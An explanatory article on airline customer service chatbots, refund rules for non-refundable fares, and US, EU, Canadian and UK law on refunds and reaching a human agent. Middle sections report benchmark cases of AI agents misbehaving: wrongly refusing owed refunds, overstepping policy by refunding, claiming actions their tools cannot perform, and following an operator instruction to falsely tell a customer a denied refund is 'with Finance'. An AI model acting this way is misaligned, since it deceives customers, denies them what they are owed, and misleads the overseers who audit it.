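# Airline customer service chatbots: refund rules, refusals and escalation to a person

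## Non-refundable fares and how airline chatbots handle them

An airline customer service chatbot is a program that answers passengers in conversation, usually in the airline's app or on its website. Passengers ask about baggage and gates, and whether they can cancel a trip, move it to another day, or get the fare back. Some chatbots only give information. Others, known as AI agents, run on a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text how to produce more of it) and can also act, for example by cancelling a booking. Air India's chatbot, AI.g, handles about 40,000 queries a day, according to *How Azure AI helped Air India reinvent customer service* (2026) by Microsoft, the airline's technology supplier. Delta Air Lines opened its chatbot, Delta Concierge, to every member of its loyalty programme in August 2026.

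Refund requests are difficult for airline chatbots because many passengers hold non-refundable fares, which the airline does not return if the passenger chooses not to travel. These passengers may still have a legal right to a refund if the airline cancels the flight or significantly changes it.

### Why airlines sell tickets they will not refund

An empty seat is worth nothing to an airline once the aircraft door closes, and a passenger who cancels the day before leaves little time to resell it. For this reason, the global airline trade association IATA, in its *Position Paper on Pricing Freedom for Airlines*, presents the non-refundable fare as the cheaper choice for people who are ready to commit, and one that airlines can afford to offer only because they can count on the revenue. Doug Parker, then chief executive of American Airlines, made the same point to reporters, saying of such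 tickets, "We knew that seat was going to be filled" (Fortune, *American Airlines Might Soon Stop You From Changing Your Nonrefundable Flight Tickets*, 2018).

Economists add a second motive, which is to sort customers by offering two kinds of ticket. Escobari and Jindapon (2014), in *Price Discrimination through Refund Contracts in Airlines*, give an example whose numbers can be read as dollars. A holidaymaker values a trip at $500 and has a 60% chance of going. A business traveller values it at $800 but has only a 30% chance of going. Both dislike risk. For a non-refundable ticket, the holidaymaker will pay at most $268 and the business traveller at most $185. The airline therefore offers a non-refundable fare of $268 and a refundable fare of $800, and each traveller picks the ticket meant for them. Of the $532 difference between the fares, $232 is what the right to a refund is worth to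 the holidaymaker. The remaining $300 is price discrimination, because the airline charges the business traveller more for valuing the trip more.

Escobari and Jindapon collected fares for 96 US flights that left on 22 June 2006, each on a route where only one airline flew non-stop. Refundable tickets cost 51% more on average, and the gap closed mainly in the last two weeks before departure, when people learn whether they will travel. These are old prices from routes with little competition, so I wouldn't apply the 51% to today's fares.

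Whether passengers benefit is less clear than IATA suggests. Scott (2022), in *Pricing Dynamics and Screening Mechanisms*, used data on nearly 200,000 itineraries from one North American airline in 2019. Passengers cancelled about 12% of them, and cancelled non-refundable tickets least often. Scott modelled how those passengers chose and then changed the rules in the model. Softer cancellation fees on the middle fare helped passengers but cost the airline more than passengers gained, which favours the airlines' argument. However, removing the US rule that gives buyers 24 hours to cancel or hold a fare raised the airline's earnings by less than passengers lost. Some compulsory flexibility therefore seems worthwhile, at least in a model of one airline.

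Fairness is another argument for holding firm. If an airline returns the money to whoever argues longest, the traveller who argued has bought an $800 ticket for $268, while the one who accepted the first refusal has lost the fare. In a sample dialogue from *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025), a language model playing a passenger asks for a 10% refund on a basic economy ticket, the cheapest fare type, then for a voucher, then for some recognition of loyalty. The AI agent refuses every time and cites the same rule.

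Equal treatment still allows exceptions, such as Delta's written one for the death of the passenger, a close relative or a travelling companion. Other exceptions are not in the written rules. Johnny Bosche, who runs a company that sells call-centre technology to airlines, told the travel news site PhocusWire that waivers can happen case by case, especially when flights are disrupted. Some airlines also sell exceptions, such as Frontier's "Cancel for Any Reason" option, which Falconer (2026) reported in October in *Frontier Airlines launches AI-powered ‘Cancel for Any Reason’ flexibility option*.

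### Refund, credit, fee and fare difference

Passengers use "money back" to mean several things. A refund returns the price to the original form of payment. A travel credit is a voucher for a future trip, which Delta calls an eCredit. A change fee is a charge for moving to another flight, and the fare difference is any extra cost of the new flight. Airlines long relied on change fees. *U.S. airlines isolated in bid to scrap change fees forever* (Rucinski and Frost, 2020) describes a strategy of attracting passengers with low fares and then charging them for changes. US carriers began to give up this strategy during the pandemic but kept charging the fare difference.

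Delta's *Change or Cancel Overview* has the terms that apply once the first 24 hours after purchase are over:

| Delta fare | To change the flight | To cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Basic (basic economy) | Fee of $0–$400, plus fare difference | Credit for the remaining value, less $99–$500 |
| Classic (non-refundable) | Fee of $0–$400, plus fare difference | Credit for the remaining value, less $0–$400 |
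| Extra or refundable | Fare difference only | Refund |

If a passenger cancels a $350 Basic ticket and the airline charges a $99 cancellation fee, the passenger gets the remaining $251 as credit, not cash. A chatbot that answers "you will get $251 back" gives the right amount but misleads the passenger by implying a refund.

Different rules apply when the airline, rather than the passenger, changes the plan. According to the US Department of Transportation's *Refunds*, the holder of a non-refundable ticket who decides not to travel gets no refund if the flight operates as scheduled, but does get one if the airline cancels or significantly changes the flight and the passenger then declines to travel. For example, a passenger who asks on Monday to cancel a domestic trip may have no claim, but if the airline moves the departure four hours earlier on Tuesday and the passenger asks again, they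 are due a full refund.

### Four kinds of software

The oldest design is the scripted menu, where the passenger picks from buttons ("change my flight", "request a refund") and follows a path that airline staff wrote in advance. Such a chatbot cannot make up rules, but it fails when no button fits or the passenger presses the wrong one.

A retrieval chatbot searches the airline's policy pages for relevant passages, and a language model turns them into an answer. It can handle questions that nobody scripted, but its answers can be no better than the pages. For example, according to a note on Delta's *Cancel or Refund Your Flight*, basic economy customers cannot change their ticket once the 24-hour period ends, but Delta's overview with the table above lists a fee for that change. A careful reader can guess that the rule depends on where the trip starts. A chatbot that retrieved only one of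 the two pages would confidently give an answer that the other page contradicts.

An AI agent goes further because it can call tools, which are functions in the airline's systems. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test airline agent with tools to read a reservation, check a flight's status, cancel a booking, send a compensation certificate and transfer the passenger to a human employee. Delta Concierge moved in this direction within a year. Delta said the first version answered questions and looked up bags and credits for signed-in members. By August 2026, according to Future Travel Experience's *Delta rolls out AI-powered Concierge to all SkyMiles Members* (2026), it could cancel an eligible flight in the chat and then either issue an eCredit itself or submit a refund request. It can cancel only whole itineraries, according to Delta's *More control,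 fewer taps*. Early in 2026, Air India was still trialling agents that process refunds.

The fourth kind of software drafts replies for employees to send. In October 2026 a frequent flyer who had complained to Delta about its chat representatives received an email that opened with a leftover line offering a "more polished and professional version with a warm, empathetic tone". *Delta Emails Diamond Medallion, Forgets To Delete AI Prompt* (Schlappig, 2026) reports this single case second-hand, from a post on X. Still, a human signature does not prove that a human read the text closely, and a wrong sentence about refunds could get through in the same way.

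### One request, step by step

To properly answer a passenger who types "I want to cancel and get my money back," an AI agent has to work out who is asking, what they bought, who changed the trip and why, and how the rules apply.

Identifying a passenger is easy inside an app where they have signed in. It is harder elsewhere because airlines struggle to recognise the same person across phone, web and chat, the technology provider Amadeus told PhocusWire. Even a signed-in passenger may have two trips. Delta Concierge goes to the nearest upcoming one, which saves time unless the passenger means the other. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a set of tests for business software, includes a shop where an agent has to act on the right one of two similar customer accounts.

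Next the agent checks the booking's cabin, time of purchase and insurance, and whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip. Mistakes at this step can cost the airline money. *MemComposer* (2026), a paper on training agents to use memories of earlier tasks, includes a simulated case in which a customer wants a full refund because of a change of plan. The agent replies that the booking is less than 24 hours old, cancels it and refunds $104. According to the review beside the transcript, the agent should have refused the request and left the booking in place.

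The agent also has to establish whether the airline or the passenger changed the trip. It can ask, but passengers don't always know that the airline has moved their flight, and someone whose plans collapsed because of a schedule change may well answer "change of plan". Some will misstate the reason. In one test case in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a customer who booked by accident rewords the reason to get round the rule. It is safer to look up the flight's status and compare it with what the passenger bought. Airlines also have an interest in the answer. During the pandemic, the US Department of Transportation (2020) warned that it would closely examine any allegation that an airline had misled a passenger about a flight's status to avoid offering a refund.

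*τ-bench* (2024) tests AI agents that serve simulated airline customers. Under its rules, anyone can cancel within 24 hours of booking or if the airline cancelled the flight, and business class passengers can always cancel. Otherwise, passengers need travel insurance and a reason that it covers. If the passenger has flown any part of the trip, the agent must transfer the case to a person. The cancellation tool doesn't check these rules, so only the agent can prevent a cancellation that breaks them.

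A chatbot can easily stop checking the rules too early and wrongly refuse a refund. For example, it may refuse because insurance does not cover an accidental booking, even though the passenger is in business class and could have cancelled for any reason. The tone an operator sets can also affect the result. *DRIP-R* (2026) tested four models on ambiguous retail return policies and found that agents with a "very helpful" persona denied refunds significantly less often than agents with a "direct" one. The effect was modest (Cramér's V was 0.19, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one).

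An agent can also follow its rules exactly and still wrongly refuse a refund, because the rules themselves are wrong. The τ-bench rules let an uninsured economy passenger cancel for a refund if the airline cancels the flight, but not if the airline delays it by five hours. Under the Department of Transportation's rules, a US domestic passenger who decides not to travel after such a delay is entitled to a refund.

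Finally, the agent acts, refuses or escalates to a human employee. Under the policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a successor to τ-bench, it must list the details of any booking change and get an explicit yes before making it. It must deny requests that break the rules, and it may transfer a passenger only when the request is beyond its own tools. Read literally, that doesn't allow a transfer for a passenger who thinks a refusal is mistaken, because the agent can refuse requests itself. Agents can also claim to have done things they cannot do. One of the Era tests asks an agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, although none of its tools can issue one.

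### Two errors, one of them quiet

These mistakes end in either a wrongful refusal or a wrongful promise. In a wrongful refusal, the chatbot denies a passenger something that the law, the contract or the airline's own policy entitles them to. I'd also count it as a wrongful refusal if the chatbot offers a credit without saying that the passenger has a right to money. In a wrongful promise, the chatbot tells a passenger they can have something that the airline's policy does not allow.

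A wrongful promise tends to surface when the passenger tries to claim what was promised. Jake Moffatt's dispute with Air Canada began when the airline rejected his claim for a reduced fare that its chatbot had said was available. If the agent pays immediately, there is no dispute, but an auditor can find the payment in the accounts. Until there is a claim or a payment, the promise can stay hidden. In another *MemComposer* case, the agent repeatedly offered compensation that the policy did not justify, yet it passed the automatic check, which compared only the booking records, and these had not changed.

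When a chatbot wrongly refuses a refund, the passenger either believes it or doubts it but decides that $200 is not worth an afternoon's effort, and the matter ends there. The booking looks exactly as it would after a correct refusal. The conversation may even count as a success. Microsoft's 97% "success rate" for Air India's chatbot means only that 3% of queries went on to a human agent.

An operator can make the refusal even harder to see, so that the customer doesn't know there is a decision to contest. In one of the Era tests, the operator instructs the agent never to mention that a refund was denied and to say instead that the request is with Finance, although nobody has sent it there.

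An airline that relies only on complaints to correct its chatbot will hear about wrongly promised refunds far more often than wrongly refused ones, so its corrections will gradually make the chatbot refuse more requests. To find the wrongful refusals, someone has to recheck a sample of refused requests against the booking, the flight's history and the law.

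## Refunds the law requires whatever the fare rules say

Anyone who rechecks a refused refund request has to know what the airline owed the passenger under both its fare rules and the law. The law differs between the United States, the European Union, Canada and the United Kingdom.

### When the airline cancels or changes a US flight

For flights to, from or within the United States, the main law is *Refunds for cancelled or significantly delayed or changed flights* (49 U.S.C. 42305), which Congress added to the U.S. Code in May 2024. It expressly covers non-refundable tickets on both US and foreign airlines. If the airline cancels the flight, or significantly delays or changes it, and the passenger turns down both the replacement flight and any voucher, the airline must refund the whole fare, including taxes and fees for extras.

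Under the statute, a delay is significant, at a minimum, if the passenger would arrive three hours late on a domestic trip or six hours late on an international one. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Refunds and Other Consumer Protections II* (2024), which implements the statute in 14 CFR Part 260, also covers a departure three hours early (six on international trips), a different origin or destination airport, an extra connection or a seat in a lower cabin. For a passenger with a disability, a different connecting airport or a substitute aircraft without an accessibility feature they need also qualifies, and companions on the same reservation can then get refunds too.

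The airline has to measure these changes against the original schedule. Suppose that in March it moves a domestic arrival two hours later, and in April it adds another 90 minutes. The passenger will arrive three and a half hours late and can claim a refund. A chatbot that compares the new time only with the time set in March will find a 90-minute change and refuse the refund.

The regulation calls these refunds automatic because the passenger doesn't have to file a claim. Formally, the airline owes the refund on request, but passengers count as requesting one if they reject the airline's offer, if the airline cancels their flight and offers nothing else, or if they never answer an offer and the flight leaves without them. In July 2024 Airlines for America, the US carriers' trade association, asked the department not to treat silence about a replacement flight as a rejection. The department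 replied that the wording of the statute did not allow this.

If a chatbot offers a later flight and the passenger stops replying and stays at home, the airline owes a refund, although the operator's records may show only a closed conversation. The passenger also doesn't have to give the flight change as the reason for cancelling. If someone writes "please cancel, my plans have changed" three days after the airline moved a domestic flight by four hours, a natural reading of the rule is that they are rejecting the changed flight, unless they had already accepted the new time.

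Under the regulation, the airline has seven business days to refund a credit card payment and 20 calendar days to refund any other form of payment, including debit cards. A chatbot that promises every customer their money "within seven days" will mislead some of them.

An airline may offer a voucher or travel credit instead of a refund, but the offer must clearly state its terms and the passenger's right to a full refund. The credit must last at least five years, and the airline can't assume that the passenger accepts it. If a chatbot reports a cancellation and asks "Shall I turn your fare into a credit?" without mentioning the right to a refund, the offer breaks the rule even if the passenger taps yes.

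If a passenger bought a ticket from an online travel agency and the agency's name is on the card statement, the agency has to make the refund, and the airline must tell the agency without delay whether the passenger qualifies. The airline's chatbot can send these passengers to the agency, but it would be wrong to tell them they aren't owed a refund.

The same rules also impose one duty that applies when the passenger gives up the trip. The department set 25 April 2025 as the date from which airlines must issue travel credits or vouchers to passengers affected by a serious communicable disease. These passengers are entitled to credit, not cash, but telling a sick passenger "no changes, no credit" could still be a wrongful refusal.

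### The first 24 hours

A separate US rule, 14 CFR 259.5, helps passengers who change their minds. An airline must either let customers hold a fare for 24 hours without paying or let them cancel without penalty within 24 hours of booking. An airline that offers free holds need not offer free cancellation as well.

The right has two other conditions. The customer must book at least seven days before departure, and must book with the airline itself, since the department does not apply the rule to tickets from travel agents. Someone who buys a ticket on Sunday night for that Friday's flight has no right to cancel free of charge on Monday morning. If the flight leaves on the Friday after, they do. The fare type makes no difference, and a basic economy ticket qualifies like any other. (The simulated airline in τ-bench has no seven-day condition, so its rule is more generous than the law.)

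European law has no equivalent rule. EU consumers can withdraw from many online purchases within 14 days, but that right does not cover passenger transport.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The Department of Transportation has announced one exception to its enforcement of these refunds, which concerns changes of flight number. Part 260 defines a cancelled flight partly by its number. If an airline sells a seat on flight 410 and then operates the same trip as flight 2410, it has cancelled flight 410, even if the aircraft leaves from the same gate at the same time.

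The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Airline Refunds and Other Consumer Protections* (2025) paused enforcement of refunds for renumbered flights from 5 December 2025 until 30 June 2026. The airline must still rebook the passenger on the new number, and the trip must not change significantly. In July 2026 the department extended the pause to 7 July 2027, according to *DOT Signals Deregulatory Shift for Aviation Consumer Protection* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cozen O'Connor. The department introduced the pause because airlines renumber flights for reasons that passengers rarely notice. American Airlines told the department that it does so when a route moves between its own aircraft and a regional partner's, or between regional partners. Alaska and Hawaiian needed to renumber tens of thousands of flights after their merger.

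The pause is meant to last while the department writes a new rule, known as Refund III, that would narrow the definition of a cancellation. The department had aimed to publish a proposal in February 2026, but in mid-July Cozen O'Connor still described it as forthcoming. The statute leaves room for such a rule because it does not define "cancelled flight". But it does set the three-hour and six-hour minimums, the payment deadlines and the five-year life of a credit, so the department cannot weaken them by regulation.

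Until the rule changes, a renumbered flight still legally counts as cancelled, and the department has promised only not to act against an airline that withholds the refund. A chatbot can accurately tell the passenger that the trip is going ahead under a new number, but "You have no right to a refund" would be an overstatement. An AI agent could also easily make the opposite mistake if it looks up the old number, finds it marked as cancelled and refunds a passenger whose trip hasn't changed.

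Marketplace's *If your next flight gets delayed or canceled, compensation could look different* (2026) lists ten kinds of disruption that will no longer count as the airline's fault under another recent rule. They include aircraft damage from extreme weather, cyberattacks on airlines that follow the security rules, the removal of an unruly passenger, and unscheduled maintenance that cannot wait. The rule was due to take effect in October 2026 but will now start in February 2027.

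The list affects the help that airlines promise when a disruption is within their control, such as meals, hotel rooms and vouchers, but it doesn't affect refunds, because section 42305 contains no test of fault. If hail damages an aircraft in March 2027 and the airline cancels the flight, a stranded passenger may have to pay for their own hotel, but the airline still owes them the fare if they decide not to travel. A chatbot is therefore wrong to reject a refund request on the grounds that the disruption was outside the airline's control.

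### The European rules, now and from October 2027

Fault doesn't affect the right to a refund in the EU either. CMS's *New European Regulation on Air Passenger Rights* (2026), a law firm's guide to Regulation 261/2004, separates the right to reimbursement or rerouting from the right to fixed compensation of €250 to €600. An airline that proves extraordinary circumstances caused the disruption, and that it could not reasonably have avoided the disruption, is exempt only from paying compensation. The regulation covers all flights leaving EU airports, and flights into the EU on EU airlines. Passengers can claim a refund if the airline cancels their flight or the flight departs at least five hours late, and the airline has seven days to pay.

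On 15 June 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on a revision of the EU's air passenger rights rules. The European Commission had proposed a revision in 2013, but the proposal stalled in the Council for more than a decade, partly because governments disagreed about how long a delay must be before compensation is due, according to Kiss's briefing for members of the Parliament, *Air passenger rights* (2026). The agreement keeps the three-hour threshold and the compensation amounts unchanged (European Commission, *Commission welcomes landmark agreement on revised air passenger rights*, 2026).

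The revision is now law but does not yet apply. Parliament passed it on 7 July by 646 votes to 12, according to the European Parliament's *Air passenger rights* (2026), and the Council approved it on 13 July. According to *What the EU's 2026 Passenger Rights Reform Means for You* (2026), by SkyRefund, a company that handles passengers' claims, the text was published in the EU's Official Journal on 2 October as Regulation (EU) 2026/2202 and entered into force on 22 October, and most of it applies from 23 October 2027. Some earlier reports, such as Kiorri and Yilmaz's *Air passengers' rights* (2026), gave mid-2027 as the expected start. A chatbot that uses the new text too early will quote rights that passengers do not yet have.

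Under the text agreed by the European Parliament and Council (2026), the airline must pay a refund automatically within seven calendar days of the passenger's choice, or within 30 days if the airport has activated its emergency plan. The refund must include any fee that an intermediary charged. The airline must clearly show the choice between money and a new flight, without preselecting either or adding steps that favour one. It must present vouchers in the same neutral way. A chat menu with a bright "Accept voucher" button and the refund hidden under "Other options" would break this rule.

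A voucher needs the passenger's explicit consent. It can last up to 12 months and be extended once by up to 12 more, after which the airline must pay out any unused balance. US law requires vouchers to last at least five years. Both laws apply to a flight from Paris to New York, so a single voucher probably cannot satisfy both.

An airline sometimes owes more than the fare. If a passenger still wants to travel after a disruption and the airline offers no comparable rerouting within three hours, the passenger may arrange their own and reclaim up to 400% of the ticket price, or €320 on an €80 ticket. An AI agent whose refund tool caps every payment at the original fare could not handle this claim.

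The revision also sets three deadlines for compensation, which is separate from refunds. Within 96 hours of the end of the journey, the airline must send passengers who may be entitled to compensation an explanation of that right and clear instructions for claiming it. The passenger then has nine months from the departure date to claim. Within 30 days of receiving the claim, the airline must either pay or justify its refusal.

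An airline that relies on extraordinary circumstances must name the event and explain how it caused this particular disruption and why reasonable measures would not have prevented it. "Operational reasons" will not be enough. The explanation should be in plain language without legal or industry jargon, according to a recital (an explanatory paragraph at the front of the law) in the European Parliament and Council's *Joint text approved by the Conciliation Committee* (2026). A language model could easily write a plausible but false paragraph about bad weather, so the chatbot must have access to the record of what happened to that flight.

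The airline also bears the burden of proving that it gave passengers the information and choices the law requires. It must provide them in a form the passenger can keep, marked with the date and time, so an offer that disappears when the chat window closes does not comply.

The revision does not create a right to reach a human employee. Passengers must be able to contact the airline "quickly, free of charge" and to "communicate effectively", so an airline could argue that a good chatbot is enough. US law, by contrast, requires airlines to give passengers access to live agents. A passenger who disputes a refusal can use the airline's complaint procedure, and the airline must give a reasoned reply within one month, or two in justified cases.

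On 20 October 2026 the European Parliament voted for a separate measure that would give passengers who buy tickets through intermediaries a standard claim form and a full refund within 14 days, according to Euronews' *EU Parliament approves standard form for claiming refunds on disrupted travel* (2026). The measure still needed the Council's approval, according to EconoTimes' *EU Parliament Backs Standard Travel Claims and Flight Refund Deadlines* (2026).

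### Canada and the United Kingdom

Canada is the exception because its Air Passenger Protection Regulations, as amended in September 2022, tie refunds for cancellations and delays of three hours or more to the cause. If the cause was within the airline's control, passengers can get a refund when the replacement flights do not meet their travel needs. If it was outside the airline's control, they can insist on a refund only when the airline cannot offer a seat that leaves within 48 hours of the original departure. For example, if a snowstorm cancels a flight from Toronto to Vancouver and the airline offers a seat the next morning, the passenger may have to take it or lose the fare. On a US domestic flight, the passenger could decline the seat and get the money back. Canadian airlines have 30 days to pay refunds. In December 2024, the Canadian Transportation Agency, which wrote the regulations,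 proposed to stop sorting disruptions by cause.

The United Kingdom kept its own copy of Regulation 261/2004 when it left the EU. After a cancellation or a five-hour delay, passengers can choose a refund, which the airline must pay within seven days. Compensation ranges from £220 to £520. The EU's revision does not change the British version, so from October 2027 an airline that flies from both London and Paris will have to apply two sets of rules.

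### One message, four situations

Consider a passenger with a $180 basic economy ticket from Denver to Boston. They bought it in the airline's app with a credit card, and the flight leaves in three weeks. The airline meets the 24-hour rule by allowing free cancellation. The passenger types, "I can't make this trip. Please cancel it and refund me." A chatbot that reads only the fare type will reply that the ticket is non-refundable, whatever has happened:

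| What has happened | What US law requires | The chatbot's refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The passenger has changed their mind, months after booking | No refund | Correct |
| The passenger booked 18 hours ago | Full refund | Wrong |
| The airline has moved the flight five hours later | Full refund if the passenger declines the new time | Wrong |
| The airline has cancelled the flight and offered another | Full refund if the passenger declines the offer | Wrong |

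The correct refusal is still incomplete if the airline's policy allows a credit, as Delta's does for many basic economy tickets. The cancelled flight is the easiest of the four cases to miss because many airlines rebook passengers automatically and the reservation then shows a confirmed seat. The passenger has not accepted that seat, though, and still has a right to a refund.

Refusing a refund for the same five-hour move would be correct on a Boston–Paris flight with a US airline, though it was wrong for Denver–Boston. On international trips, US law requires a refund only for a change of at least six hours, and EU law does not cover flights into the EU on non-EU airlines. If the passenger flies Air France instead, EU law applies, and a five-hour delay is enough for a refund. It is also enough on the return flight from Paris, whichever airline operates it.

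Under the revised EU regulation, the answer may also depend on when the airline announces the new time. If it reschedules a flight at least 14 days ahead, any delay is measured from the new departure time. A flight that is moved from noon to 5 p.m. with a month's notice, and then leaves at 5 p.m., is therefore not delayed. Moving the flight more than an hour earlier would count as a cancellation, but the definition of cancellation does not mention moves to a later time. However, a recital supports the passenger, since it describes schedule changes as having a similar impact to cancellations and delays and giving the same rights. A passenger could also argue that the noon flight never operated, because the regulation defines a flight partly by its schedule. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, an airline whose chatbot refuses these passengers is relying on the interpretation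 that favours the airline.

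## The law on chatbot refusals and on reaching a person

US law gives airline passengers a right to reach a live agent, which customers of most businesses lack. Unlike most customers, however, airline passengers can't sue under state consumer law. In Europe, passengers who want to challenge a chatbot's refusal rely mainly on general data protection and consumer law.

### A phone line, a chat or a text number

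Section 42307 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code gives airline customers the right to a live agent. Congress passed it in May 2024, in the same act as the refund statute, and it has applied since 13 September 2024. An airline must maintain a telephone line staffed by live agents, a chat in which customers can speak to a live agent "within a reasonable time, to the greatest extent practicable", or a monitored text number through which they can reach one directly. The service must be free and available at all times.

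Because section 42307 joins its options with "or", an airline that staffs a phone line around the clock meets the requirement even if its chatbot has no route to an employee. The section doesn't require the airline to show the phone number in the chat, so a passenger whose refund the chatbot refuses may have to think of phoning. An airline could also close its phone line and rely on chat or text. The "reasonable time" limit applies only to the chat option, and the section sets no limit on how long a caller may wait on hold.

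The section also does not specify what the agent must be able to do, so an employee who can repeat the chatbot's refusal but cannot overturn it is still a live agent. It is unclear whether an airline has a line "staffed by live agents" if an AI voice answers every call and transfers only some callers to a person.

The duty to provide a live agent applies only to US airlines that sell tickets for aircraft with 30 or more seats. It excludes foreign airlines because federal aviation law defines an "air carrier" as a US citizen, so a passenger flying from New York to Paris can insist on a live agent from Delta but not from Air France.

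*Implementing FAA Reauthorization Consumer Protection Mandates* (2024), a letter from the National Consumers League and eight other groups to the president and the transportation secretary, describes the section more generously, as a requirement to keep a staffed phone line. The groups also asked the Department of Transportation for a rule that would stop airlines from evading the requirement. The section lets the department write any necessary rules, but I found no sign in its announcements that it has.

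The notices the department listed in *What's New* (2026) from April 2025 to January 2026 include no rule, guidance or penalty under section 42307. In the same period, the department withdrew a wider rulemaking on passenger rights that it had opened in December 2024.

### The ban on unfair and deceptive practices

A broader law on unfair and deceptive practices and unfair methods of competition (49 U.S.C. 41712) covers US airlines, foreign airlines and ticket agents. Only the Department of Transportation can enforce it. The Federal Trade Commission polices deception in most US industries but has no such power over airlines.

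A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and no benefit to consumers or competition outweighs it. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material. The department doesn't have to prove intent under either test, so lack of intent doesn't excuse an airline whose chatbot misleads customers.

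The department applied both tests to customer service in *Order 2023-12-11* (2023), its settlement with Southwest Airlines. Over Christmas 2022 Southwest cancelled or significantly delayed more than 16,900 flights, affecting over two million passengers. Callers got busy signals or waited for hours, and Southwest dropped thousands of calls to restore its hold music. The department called this unfair because stranded passengers had no other readily available way to get help, and deceptive because Southwest advertised the call centre as open at all hours.

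An airline with a capable chatbot could use that reasoning to argue that the chatbot is another readily available way to get help. The argument is plausible when a passenger needs a new flight, since the chatbot may well find one, but much weaker when the passenger wants to contest the chatbot's own refusal.

The order also covers failures in a refund system that did not use AI. Southwest built a small website where passengers could claim refunds by entering their name and confirmation code. If someone typed the letter O for a zero, the site treated the request as invalid and showed no error message. Southwest had not asked for contact details, so it couldn't tell these passengers about the problem. Thousands believed that their refunds were on the way. In other cases, Southwest had reused a confirmation code, matched it to the wrong passenger and rejected the request because the names differed.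 Southwest identified and refunded the passengers with invalid requests only after the department audited its records.

The department treated these wrongful refusals by software as violations, which makes the order the closest US precedent for a chatbot that rejects valid claims. But the order is a settlement, so no court has tested the reasoning. Of the $140 million penalty, $33 million was credit for frequent flyer points that Southwest had already given passengers, and $72 million was an offset for future vouchers. That left $35 million for the Treasury. In *Order 2025-12-4* (2025) the department replaced the last $11 million of this with credit for Southwest's spending on its operations centre. Southwest therefore paid the government $24 million, or less than $12 for each affected passenger.

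In January 2026 the department proposed a policy of normally beginning with a warning letter and possibly going further if violations were widespread, systemic, egregious or intentional (*Notice Regarding Investigatory and Enforcement Policies and Procedures*, 2026). The maximum penalty is $75,000 per violation. Most investigations start from consumer complaints, according to the same notice, so many wrongful refusals will never reach the department.

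New rules on chatbots have also become harder to make. Since 31 July 2026, if the Department of Transportation proposes a discretionary rule that declares a practice unfair or deceptive, interested parties can obtain a hearing before a neutral officer if they make a plausible case that the rule rests on disputed facts. The department (2026) argued that this would improve its rules with little delay. Consumer groups replied that the ordinary comment process was enough.

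### What a passenger can sue for

Passengers cannot sue under section 41712 themselves, and the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 preempts, or overrides, most of the state laws they could otherwise sue under. Congress wanted competition, rather than regulators, to determine fares and services. To stop states from reintroducing regulation, it barred them from enforcing any law "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier".

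In *American Airlines, Inc. v. Wolens* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court decided how far the federal bar on state regulation of airlines extends. Frequent flyer members in Illinois had sued American for consumer fraud and breach of contract after it cut the value of credits they had already earned. The court threw out the fraud claims because the Illinois statute imposed the state's own standards on how airlines market their services. It let the contract claims proceed because enforcing a contract only holds the airline to what it agreed to.

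The U.S. Supreme Court extended the bar to judge-made law in *Northwest, Inc. v. Ginsberg* (2014). Northwest had ended the elite status of Rabbi S. Binyomin Ginsberg, who had contacted it 24 times in about half a year over travel problems. Ginsberg argued that the airline had broken the duty of good faith that Minnesota law reads into contracts. The court unanimously rejected the claim because parties in Minnesota cannot contract out of that duty, which means the state imposes it regardless of what they agree. The trial court had also dismissed Ginsberg's claims of negligent and intentional misrepresentation as preempted, and he did not appeal that ruling.

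For a passenger with a chatbot transcript, the type of error therefore matters a good deal:

- **The chatbot refused a refund that the contract of carriage promises.** The passenger can sue for breach of contract. They can recover the fare, but probably nothing extra for the false statement.
- **The chatbot promised a refund that the contract does not allow.** The natural claim is negligent misrepresentation, which is how Jake Moffatt won against Air Canada in a Canadian tribunal. In the United States, the airline would argue that the claim is preempted. The passenger would have to persuade the court that the chatbot's promise became part of the contract.
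- **The chatbot refused a refund that only federal law requires.** Unless the contract repeats the federal rule, the passenger may have to leave the matter to the department.

### State chatbot laws

California's AB 1609 is the most ambitious state law on customer service chatbots. The governor signed it on 28 September 2026, and it should take effect in January 2027 (full text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609*, 2026). It covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue and does not exempt airlines. A business must not pass off a chatbot as human. If a customer asks for a person during business hours, the business must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or give them an appointment within one business day.

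AB 1609 closes one of the gaps in section 42307, because it applies to every platform on which the business offers customer service. An airline with a staffed phone line would still need to give customers a way to reach a person from its chatbot. But AB 1609 is weaker in other ways. It doesn't apply at night, and only public prosecutors can enforce it, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. It also excuses failures caused by emergencies or unforeseen events, so an airline might not have to comply when a storm strands thousands of passengers.

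An earlier draft set stricter time limits, giving businesses five minutes to connect a customer to a person. The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) objected that this was too rigid.

It is uncertain whether California can enforce AB 1609 against airlines. An airline would argue that customer service is part of its "service" under the Deregulation Act, and that Congress has already decided how passengers reach a person. It makes no difference that AB 1609 applies to all large businesses, since the Illinois fraud statute was general too. California's best answer is that the federal appeals court covering the state reads "service" narrowly, to mean things like schedules and routes. In 2016 that court held that the Act did not bar a state-law claim that United Airlines' airport kiosks were inaccessible to blind passengers.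 The claim still failed because federal disability rules already governed kiosks. An airline could likewise argue that section 42307 already governs access to a person, but the argument would be weaker because that is one short section without regulations.

Other states have narrower laws. Under the Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025), a business must tell consumers that they are not dealing with a human if they might reasonably think otherwise. A breach violates the state's unfair trade practices act, the kind of statute the Supreme Court refused to apply to American Airlines. Airlines would probably do better to comply than to fight over one line of text, but the courts may not make them. State laws that require sellers to disclose personalised pricing raise the same problem, and no court has tested whether they apply to airfares, according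 to Elliott's *Pace the frontier?* (2026).

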